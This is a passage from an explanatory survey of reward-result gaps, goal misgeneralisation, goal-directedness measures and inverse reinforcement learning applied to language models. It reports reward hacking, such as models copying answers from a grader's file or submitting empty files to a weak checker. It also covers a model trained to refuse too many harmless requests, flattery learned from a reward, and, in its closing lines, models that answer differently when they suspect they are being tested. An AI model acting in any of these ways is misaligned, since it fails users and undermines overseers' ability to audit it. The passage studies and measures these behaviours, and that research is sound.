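| Desk | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.71, 0.71 | 2 |

With this choice of distance, 2 is the maximum, and it means that the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders.

### What a small distance guarantees

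Write J₁(π) for the expected discounted reward of policy π under the reward R₁. Suppose someone relies on a different reward, R₂, and moves from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because π₂ is at least as good under R₂. Skalse and colleagues prove that the loss under R₁ is limited:

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

The bracket is the range between the best and worst policies, d is the STARC distance, and U is a constant that is the same for every pair of rewards. They also prove that, for any two rewards, some such move loses at least L times the range times the distance, where L is another positive constant. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and any other measure that satisfies both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

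The theorem does not give the size of U in a particular building, so a distance alone doesn't translate into a percentage. For example, the fined reward is at a distance of 0.48 from the Kitchen reward, and the engineer who used the fined reward to choose between pacing and staying at Desk lost 4.7 out of a possible range of 9.

Skalse and colleagues also tested the measure on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.86 for a standard version of STARC, compared with 0.78 for each of two earlier measures, which remove shaping but not S′-redistribution. Estimates from samples are less reliable. In a simulation of an arm reaching for a target, the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimated distance between the true reward and its negative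 was 1.71. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but an estimate of 0.9 in such an environment could correspond to a true distance of 0.

Even with an exact distance measure, the gap between the reward an optimal agent was given and the reward it appears to follow has no single size, because its policy is compatible with many rewards. For the perfect robot, these include the Kitchen reward, at distance 0, and the zero reward, at distance 1. Excluding rewards that make other buttons equally good still leaves distances of up to about 0.77. For a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal agent, the gap is a single number if the observer has the right behavioural model, because all the compatible rewards rank policies the same way and so are at distance 0 from one another.

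The gap can still be hard to interpret. The robot that presses the better button 71% of the time has no gap, although it collects only 6.4 of the available reward of 9, because the model treats the loss as noise. If training on the Kitchen reward instead produced a robot that presses the better button 60% of the time at Desk and 99% of the time in the Kitchen, an observer who assumes it is Boltzmann-rational would find a gap of 0.68. The robot may value the rooms differently from its engineers, or it may have had too little practice at Desk.

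### The agent that ran past the coin

Testing an agent in a new environment can show whether it lacks skill or has the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) study agents that keep their skills in new conditions but use them to pursue something other than the reward they were trained on. They call the reward that such an agent appears to optimise its "behavioural objective", and link it to Leike and colleagues' reward-result gap.

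Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

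In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. They compared the agent with a simple program that moves right, sometimes jumping, regardless of where the coin is. They also tested their own method, ACE, which uses unlabelled images from 50 of the new levels to produce two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side.

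| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Program that ignores the coin | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person chose between the candidates | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent's lead of 3.6 points may come entirely from dying less often. Armstrong and colleagues also watched it jump against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it. Their best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, although they present ACE as a solution. Their work shows more clearly that choosing between the two rewards took little human input once the system had produced both.

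On the training levels, the rewards for "get the coin" and "reach the end" are given at the same moments, so the same policy maximises both. An observer could not have learned from any amount of that behaviour which reward the agent would follow later. The STARC distance between the two rewards is also zero on those levels. It becomes positive only with the transition function of the new levels, where the character can reach the end without getting the coin. A statement about the reward-result gap is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the environment.

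The training reward was correct throughout but did not prevent the problem. Varying the training levels helped. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly reduced the failures. In a maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in the training reward favoured colour over shape, so the choice must have come from the learning algorithm and the network.

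Behaviour on the new levels also fits more than one reward. The CoinRun agent might have been seeking the wall beside the coin instead of the right-hand side. To test this, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right, which fits a reward for moving right. But the values given by the critic, a second network that estimates future reward and guides training, fit a reward for reaching the wall. They were highest just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them.

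Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found the same pattern outside video games. They showed the language model Gopher ten examples of sums with two unknown letters, in which the computer asked for each missing value before answering. Given "6 + 2", Gopher asked "What's 6?" The examples fitted both the goal of asking only when necessary and the goal of always asking at least one question, but Gopher's needless question fits only the second.

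*Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* counts a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the model could do the intended task after a little tuning, which excludes models that lack the skill. Its definition requires only that the behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well, so the model doesn't have to represent a goal internally or want anything.

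### Does everything have a goal?

Any behaviour maximises some reward function, so finding one that fits an agent does not show that the agent has a goal. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this point in 2018, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, against a popular argument about advanced AI. Coherence arguments show that an agent whose choices do not maximise the expected value of some utility function could switch to a strategy that does better in at least one situation and never does worse. Some readers had concluded from this that a sufficiently intelligent system must pursue goals. The standard illustration of Shah's objection, which AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* repeats, is a creature that just twitches, whose behaviour perfectly maximises a reward for making exactly those twitches.

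The indicator reward is also the basis of an objection. Suppose an observer watches a robot whose motors run on random numbers, constructs the indicator reward afterwards, and concludes that the robot wants to twitch. The observer might then expect the robot to guard its batteries so that it can twitch for longer, but it won't. The reward fits everything the robot has done but doesn't help predict what it will do next.

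The objection leaves open the possibility that some machines have goals. If we already know that a system cares about outcomes in the world, we can use coherence arguments to infer something about how it will trade one outcome against another. Training can give us reason to believe that it does care about outcomes, since a developer who rewards an agent for results is unlikely to produce one that values a particular series of movements for its own sake. But then the evidence for a goal comes from the training and the system's behaviour, and the existence of a reward function compatible with that behaviour adds no evidence.

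### Scoring a goal by what it predicts

A natural reply, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that we may credit a system with a goal when doing so helps us predict it. Orseau and colleagues' *Agents and Devices* (2018) turns this into a contest between two explanations. Langosco and colleagues restate it as two formulas:

p(path | agent) = Σ p(path | R) × prior(R), summed over rewards R

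p(path | device) = Σ p(path | d) × prior(d), summed over fixed policies d

Comparing two probabilities gives the probability that a system is an agent. The first is the probability of the system's observed path if it is pursuing some reward. The second is the probability of that path if the system follows some fixed rule for responding to each situation.

Langosco and colleagues tested this on a grid where each candidate reward is 1 in one square and 0 elsewhere. The first two columns of numbers below show the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means the explanation predicts the path better.

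| What the policy does | As an agent | As a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when its own starting point moves | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method classifies the policy that goes to the wrong place as purposeful and the stuck policy as not purposeful, which separates a wrong goal from a lack of skill. It can also measure how briefly a path can be described, because the negative logarithm of the path's probability is the length of an efficient code for it. A reward that only lists a robot's twitches is as long as the list, so it does not shorten the description. Langosco and colleagues warn that in complex environments, sensible prior probabilities for rewards are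 hard to choose and the sums quickly become too large to compute.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, drop the contest with devices and compare the goal with chance. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), takes a candidate reward and forms its soft-optimal policy π_β at every level of rationality β, which is 1 divided by the temperature. It then finds how much better the best of these policies predicts the agent's actions than a guess that gives each of k actions the same probability:

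MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k) ) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions, and E is the average over the situations and actions that the agent's policy produces. If the reward to test is unknown, the measure is the highest score over a class of rewards.

In one example, a mouse can go towards a piece of cheese or away from it, and the reward is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, which requires β = log 2. The average log-probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting by coin toss gives log 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. Doubling the reward halves the best β and leaves MEG unchanged.

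A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because failing so consistently is not accidental either, and they note that one could give the score a minus sign in such cases. The score by itself therefore does not rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed explanation, in which an agent has the opposite reward and plans to minimise it.

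The measure avoids the twitching problem only if the observer leaves the agent's actions out of the reward. The robot described earlier presses "go" in both rooms and paces forever. If the reward can depend only on the room, a soft-optimal model that gives "go" a probability of p at Desk must give it 1 − p in the Kitchen. The robot presses "go" equally often in each room, so the model predicts best with p = 0.5, and the robot scores 0. If the reward can depend on the button, the robot gets the maximum score, as does every other deterministic policy. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. The measure can also miss a goal, as it would if the pacing robot were trying to raise its step count but scored 0 because nobody measured steps.

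One of their experiments shows that a reward-result gap can appear even when training has worked perfectly. They took an optimal policy on a small grid and made its task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. The policy's MEG for the true reward fell, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the policy is optimizing for that reward. Its highest MEG over a class of other rewards stayed high. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a reward for those squares alone predicted its behaviour better than the reward it was optimal for.

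MEG also depends on the situations the agent encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first action and so lead to different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that studying a network's internal algorithm might avoid some of these problems, but they say this field is in its infancy.

### Reward as a cause of behaviour

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that the reward used to train an agent causes its behaviour but need not be the agent's aim, even when the agent behaves as if it has a goal. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. A person who eats pizza because they like pizza, and would turn down a pill that gave the same pleasure without the pizza, is not a reward optimiser.

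The argument starts from the role of reward in policy-gradient methods, which engineers commonly use to train neural networks. Reward enters only as a number in an update that makes some actions more likely in some situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computation led to the tidying, such as recognising rubbish and moving the arm. If that computation did not involve the button, the update does not train the robot to consider it. Once the robot is clever enough to understand the button, it may foresee that pressing the button itself would change it into a robot that no longer tidies up, and so decide not to press it.

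Many researchers respond that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the only rewarded object in training is red, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet people mostly pursue food, love and other things that used to accompany it. Theorems that guarantee training will find the reward-maximising policy assume that the agent tries every option often enough, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

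In a 2023 note, Turner limits the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. Turner also concedes that some people care about reward for its own sake, and that training on a wide mix of tasks could reinforce thoughts about reward, because reward is what the tasks have in common. An early commenter agreed that learned policies are probably not purely optimising anything, but doubted that they depart from pure optimisation in the particular ways Turner describes, since training does search for high-reward policies.

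The rewards "put rubbish in the bin" and "make the person press the button" coincide in training, like the coin and the end of the level. Turner predicts which of them a trained agent will follow when they no longer coincide, and an experiment by Shah and colleagues supports the prediction. Their agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and was penalised repeatedly, although it could see its own reward at every step.

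The language models that copied answers from a grader's file or submitted empty files to a weak checker are counterevidence, because they pursued a passing score instead of doing the task. The worst of them did this in about 14% of cases, which is too often to dismiss, though not "reliably".

### How far behaviour predicts behaviour

An observer who knows exactly what an agent is trying to achieve may still be unable to predict its behaviour in new conditions, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much past behaviour reveals. They assume that the agent uses an internal model of cause and effect to maximise a known utility, and that this model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the training environment. The observer sees all those results but not the model.

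In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. During training, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 cures all of these patients and treatment 0 cures half of them. The system then treats new patients who all take a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. The observer cannot be sure that the system will choose treatment 1 for them, even though it looks like the obvious choice. The other 60% of the training patients never had good blood pressure, so the data do not show how they would have responded to either treatment with good blood pressure.

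The 40% contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to treatment 1's advantage. The other 60% could contribute anything from −0.6 (if treatment 0 cured them all and treatment 1 cured none) to +0.6 (if the reverse were true). The advantage that the system attributes to treatment 1 therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Bellot and colleagues give two explicit causal models, one where this advantage is negative and one where it is positive, and both match the training data exactly.

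The range is narrower when the new conditions were more common in training. If patients with good blood pressure had made up more than two-thirds of the training group, with the same cure rates, the advantage would be positive in every model that fits, and the observer could rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues give the exact condition for ruling out a decision in this way, and show that observing the system in several environments narrows the range further. They also prove that if the system learns only that something has changed, and not how, no behaviour in the old environment rules out any decision in the new one.

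The limits widen when the agent's goal is uncertain as well. Suppose the system has learned its own idea of health instead of the measure its developers use, but agrees with that measure in at least 90% of the cases where it indicates that a patient is well. The observer can guarantee only that treatment 1's advantage is above −0.64, instead of −0.4. With no known link between the two ideas of health, the guarantee falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and the observer can't use the system's past behaviour to predict which treatment it will choose.

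## Recovering rewards from trained language models

Developers often train a language model to earn reward while staying close to an earlier version of itself. If this training succeeds completely, anyone with access to both models' probabilities can calculate the reward, except for an added term that depends only on the prompt. An auditor without those probabilities has to infer a reward from the models' outputs. Researchers have tried this since 2024, mostly on small models they had trained with a known reward.

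Language models are an easy case for IRL in one respect. Sun and van der Schaar point out that the transition function is known exactly, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text.

### Reading the reward from two models' probabilities

Engineers call the earlier version the reference model. Let π_ref(y | x) be the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x, and let π(y | x) be the trained model's probability. For each prompt, training maximises

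Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, a penalty weighted by β. The objective resembles that of a soft-optimal agent, except that it penalizes divergence from the reference model instead of rewarding randomness.

As for a soft-optimal agent, the maximum requires one quantity, here r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), to be the same for every answer. If c(x) is this common value, then

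r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + c(x)

The reward can be written as r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + c(x), where π is the trained model, π_ref is the reference model and β is the penalty weight. The first term is the implicit reward, and the second depends only on the prompt x. Solving for π gives π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and c(x) = β log Z(x).

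*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to train language models without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, which makes training simpler and more stable, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). Only the difference between two answers' rewards matters in the Bradley–Terry model, so c(x) cancels. Engineers can then put the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjust the language model until the formula predicts people's choices.

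Suppose a user asks a chatbot to judge a weak poem, the chatbot has three possible answers, and β is 0.5:

| Answer | Training reward | Reference model | Trained model | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0 | 50% | 18% | −1.03 | −0.51 |
| Tactful | 0.5 | 30% | 29% | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Flattering | 1 | 20% | 53% | 0.97 | 0.49 |

Here Z is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × e + 0.2 × e² = 2.79, so c is 0.5 × log 2.79 = 0.51. Adding 0.51 to each implicit reward gives back the training rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1.

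The implicit reward depends on how training changed each probability, so an observer needs the reference model. Someone who wrongly assumed the three answers were equally likely before training would conclude that tact is worth 0.24 more than bluntness, instead of 0.5. The observer also needs β, since doubling it doubles every implicit reward.

Because the prompt term c(x) is unknown, we can't tell from the trained model how good one prompt is compared with another. If the reward model gave 10 extra points to every answer to a prompt about poetry, the trained model's probabilities would be the same. The bonus would matter if developers later used the reward to train a chatbot over whole conversations, because the chatbot could get more reward by steering users towards poetry. The term c(x) is the one number per state that can't be recovered from any soft-optimal agent's policy, with prompts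 as the states. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards which differ only by a prompt term produce the same preferences and the same optimal model, and that each family of such rewards contains one that is a pure log-ratio.

The formula assigns a reward even when training stopped short of the optimum, because any model is optimal for its own log-ratio reward, just as any policy is soft-optimal for its log-policy reward. If engineers stop the poem training early, when the probabilities are 30%, 30% and 40%, the implicit rewards are −0.26, 0 and 0.35, so flattery appears to be worth 0.60 more than bluntness instead of 1. An engineer who knows the training reward can compare 0.60 with 1 to measure the reward-result gap, but an auditor who doesn't know it can't tell whether the reward favoured flattery only mildly or training was too short.

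The log-ratio of a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. The token log-ratios do not reliably show which words earned the reward, because potential shaping can move reward from one token to the next without changing the model's probabilities.

*rePIRL* (2026) tries to recover a reward for each token from solutions written by an expert reasoning model, without access to the expert's probabilities or its reward. The paper acknowledges that a learner could copy the expert without an explicit reward. Its reason for recovering one is that developers could then combine it with other rewards to teach new abilities, or to improve answers to questions that both the expert and the copy handle badly. Both uses take the model beyond the behaviour used to fit the reward, where different rewards consistent with that behaviour may disagree.

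### Telling the trained model's outputs from the original's

An auditor who can only collect outputs can still estimate the log-ratio. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) mix one answer from the trained model with four from the original model and train a neural network to identify the trained model's answer. The network gives each answer a score R, and the probability it assigns to that answer being the trained model's is proportional to exp(R). By Bayes' rule, the true probability is proportional to π/π_ref, so the best possible scores are the log-ratios plus any number that depends only on the prompt.

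In the poem example, suppose an auditor has one flattering answer and one blunt answer, and knows that each model wrote one. The log-ratios differ by 2, so the probability that the trained model wrote the flattering answer is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or about 88%. With enough pairs, the auditor can infer the log-ratios from such frequencies.

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) and *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) use the same principle but describe it as learning from preferences. Both pair an output of the trained model with an output of the original model and label the trained model's output as preferred. No person expresses a preference at this stage. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these pairs amounts to training a classifier to distinguish the trained model's outputs from the original model's. The classifier's scores match the training reward,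 up to scale and the prompt term, only if training reached the optimum and the classifier's features can represent the reward.

### Good classifiers can be poor copies of the reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then recovered a reward from each model using a maximum-margin method, which looks for a reward that scores non-toxic texts well above toxic ones. Each reward was a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal representation of a text. On 500 held-out online comments, half of them toxic, the reward recovered from the smaller model classified 84% correctly, and the reward from the larger model classified 89% correctly.

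These figures are weak evidence that the method recovered the training reward. A preliminary demonstration with short sentences used only non-toxic outputs from the trained model and only toxic outputs from the original model. The main experiment used 1,500 comments already sorted into toxic and non-toxic. A classifier fitted to such data would learn about toxicity even if training had rewarded something else. The recovered rewards also classified the comments slightly better than the training reward did. A faithful copy would repeat the training reward's mistakes, which an auditor most needs to find.

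Joselowitz and colleagues also saved a reward function after each of 60 passes through the data for the smaller model. Eight of them classified texts about equally well but gave very different scores. Some gave large rewards to harmless texts, and others gave large penalties to toxic ones. The researchers consider this a strength, because an engineer could choose the version that matches a particular set of human preferences. But all eight came from one training run on the same data, so they differ because they were saved at different points in training rather than because people want different things.

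Patel and colleagues directly measured the distance between recovered and known rewards. They trained four small models, with 135 million to 410 million parameters, using a public toxicity classifier as the reward, and collected 20,000 pairs of outputs for each. Their method, failure-aware IRL, concentrates on "failures", pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. A second component of the reward learns only from these pairs, under stricter requirements. The method identifies failures either from the reward's own scores or with the help of correct toxicity labels.

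The table gives the results for Pythia-410M. The F1 score measures classification performance, with 1 as the best score. The last column is a simplified version of the STARC distance. It ranges from 0, where the recovered scores match the known reward up to shift and scale, to a maximum of 2.

| Method | F1 score | Distance from the known reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
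| Maximum margin, failures found with labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found with labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures found from scores | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found from scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The two best classifiers are also the furthest from the known reward. The paper's text states the opposite, that the version without labels has the smallest distance. The closest reward came from a method that used correct toxicity labels, which an auditor looking for an unknown goal would not have. Some of the distance may also be unavoidable, because the measure subtracts one average over all texts instead of one for each prompt. It can therefore count differences between prompts that cannot be recovered from any policy.

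Patel and colleagues prove that stricter requirements on failures shrink the set of rewards that fit, and conclude that the distance from the true reward cannot increase. But in their own results, the distance rose from 0.709 to 0.822 for maximum entropy. In the maximum-margin version, the stricter margin rules out some scales of the reward but no additional rankings of the texts. The reward is a weighted sum of features, so any reward that meets the ordinary margin on every pair will also meet the stricter one if all its weights are multiplied by a large enough number.

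The best evidence of recovery comes from Beigi and colleagues. They trained Llama-2-7B with each of five known reward models, covering qualities such as helpfulness and safety, and compared the reward recovered from each trained model with the original. Rank correlations ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum. The recovered and original rewards agreed on which of two answers was better in 84–88% of cases, so the recovered reward still reversed about one comparison in seven. Increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 pairs raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, and further data added little. These results are considerably better evidence of recovery than accurate classification of outputs.

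### How far the data narrow the choice

Bou and colleagues use Bayesian IRL, which keeps a probability distribution over rewards. Their reward is again a weighted sum of features of the text, and their prior gives each weight a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. Their data are pairs of outputs from before and after training against toxicity. They split these pairs into five rounds and start each round from the result of the previous one.

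Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by summing the log variances of all the weights. For Llama-3.2-1B, this total was −196 after one round of fitting and −897 after five. The reward identified the trained model's text in 76% of pairs after one round and 75% after five. They describe the narrowing as dramatic and conclude that the procedure makes the reward more identifiable.

The model represents a text with 2,048 numbers, so a fall of 701 in the total means that a typical weight's standard deviation shrank by only about 16%. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the data arrive all at once or in five rounds, so if both fits used the same pairs, the extra narrowing came from the approximation and not from the evidence. A narrow distribution can also be centred on the wrong reward, and the study did not measure how far the recovered rewards were from the known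 ones.

It is also unclear what the recovered reward responds to. Even on high-risk prompts, only 12–26% of the original models' continuations were toxic, so in most pairs the reward had to distinguish the trained model's text by something subtler than outright toxicity. This may have been slight differences in toxicity, which the training reward also scored, or accidental changes in style from training.

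Toxicity was easier to recover from larger models. The F1 score for individual texts was 0.85 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.75 with the 1-billion-parameter model. When the training reward was helpfulness, the scores were only 0.65 and 0.63.

Keeping a distribution over rewards should also show auditors where not to trust them. Bou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty of a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. The method almost guarantees this, because the variance of the reward is a sum of squared feature values, each multiplied by the variance of its weight, and it grows as the features move away from their average. In a more informative test, the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the affected outputs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the reward's uncertainty scored 0.86–0.88, while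 an ordinary toxicity classifier scored at most 0.58.

### Retraining on the recovered reward

If a recovered reward is right, training the original model on it should reproduce the trained model's behaviour. The table compares the original model, the model trained on the known reward, and a new model trained on the recovered reward. The first two rows come from Joselowitz and colleagues and the third from Beigi and colleagues.

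| Model and measure | Original | Known reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, probability of toxic text | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| Pythia-410M, probability of toxic text | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, average known reward | 2.15 | 4.55 | 4.41 |

The match for Pythia-410M means little, because training on the known reward had barely changed the model. In Patel and colleagues' experiment with SmolLM2-360M, about 4% of outputs were toxic after training on the known reward, 6% after training on the failure-aware reward and 9% after training on an ordinary IRL reward.

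Retraining a model on a recovered reward can reveal faults that classification misses. Bou and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on the reward from their first round, and the model learned to answer hostile prompts with fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but are useless as answers. The reward had been fitted to outputs from two working language models. Those outputs rarely contain such fragments, so they provided little evidence about how to score them. Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the known reward did.

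Successful retraining does not prove that the recovered reward is right. For Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's answers to those of the model trained on the known reward 48% of the time, where 50% would mean that neither was better. But direct preference optimisation, applied to the same pairs without an explicit reward, reached 49.6%, so a method that only copies behaviour can also pass this test. Despite the near-even preference, retraining removed only about half of the divergence between the model's output probabilities and those of the model trained on the known reward, reducing it from 0.046 to 0.024.

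None of these studies tested whether the recovered reward transfers to a different starting model or a new kind of task.

### Searching the recovered reward for signs of hacking

If developers trained a model with a flawed reward, an accurate reconstruction of that reward should contain the flaw. Beigi and colleagues look for such flaws by breaking the recovered reward into parts. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a large set. The reward is then approximately the sum of each active feature's contribution. A language model suggests a label for a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

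The method also needs about 100–500 examples of answers that earned a high reward by exploiting a flaw. It marks a feature as suspicious if the feature's average contribution on these examples is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal. In a model that had learned to write overlong answers, the method marked 22 features, which fell into four groups: wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. In a model that refused too many harmless requests, it marked 19, including stock refusals and hedging phrases.

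The total contribution of the suspicious features detected hacked answers well, scoring 0.86–0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Simple rules, such as flagging long answers, scored 0.58–0.79. Training the over-cautious model with a penalty on the suspicious features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. The model refused 91.2% of harmful requests, compared with 89.8% before.

The method learns what to look for from the labelled examples, although Beigi and colleagues write that it finds these patterns "without being told what to look for". They acknowledge that it may miss kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated. The features also belong to the recovered reward, and the experiments do not establish that the language model computes anything similar when it writes an answer.

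### Fitting weights to named values

The models in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers could sample from them before and after training. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also studied commercial models, whose original versions are usually unavailable. They avoided much of the ambiguity by assuming that a model weighs three named values and inferring only the weights.

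They borrow a model of polite speech that Yoon and colleagues developed for people in 2020. In each test, a language model reads about someone who has made something, such as a cake, and learns how many stars out of five the speaker would give it. It then chooses what the speaker would say from four descriptions and their negations. The assumed probability of a remark is proportional to

exp( α × [ w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression ] )

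where α, like the inverse of a temperature, determines how consistently the speaker picks the best remark. Informativeness is high if a listener would work out the true rating, and kindness is high if the listener would infer a good one. Impression measures how clearly the remark conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. This balance, φ, is another number to infer, and runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure informativeness. People who try to be both honest and kind often call a one-star cake "not amazing", which protects the baker's feelings without praising the cake.

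Murthy and colleagues fitted these numbers to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Models that reasoned briefly before answering had a φ about 0.23 higher than models that answered without reasoning, and a larger reasoning budget made no further difference. Instructions to make the listener feel good lowered φ sharply, and instructions of this kind changed the fitted weights more for models than for people.

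The researchers also followed eight training runs that combined two open models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model had a larger lasting effect than the feedback or the method. Feedback that stressed truthfulness led to a higher weight on informativeness, and feedback that stressed harmlessness led to a higher weight on kindness.

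This agreement with the aims of the feedback is encouraging, but it is the study's only evidence that the inferred weights reflect the training reward. Four of the runs used a known reward model, but the study did not compare the inferred weights with that model's scores or use the weights to retrain a model. On held-out answers, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. Beating random weights is weak evidence for the fitted weights, and a model with different values might predict the answers equally well. Murthy and colleagues accept that the three values may not be the ones that best describe language models.

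A model that suspects it is being tested may also answer such questions differently from how it would answer a user. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warn in *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK's AI Security Institute, that AI systems may become harder to audit.
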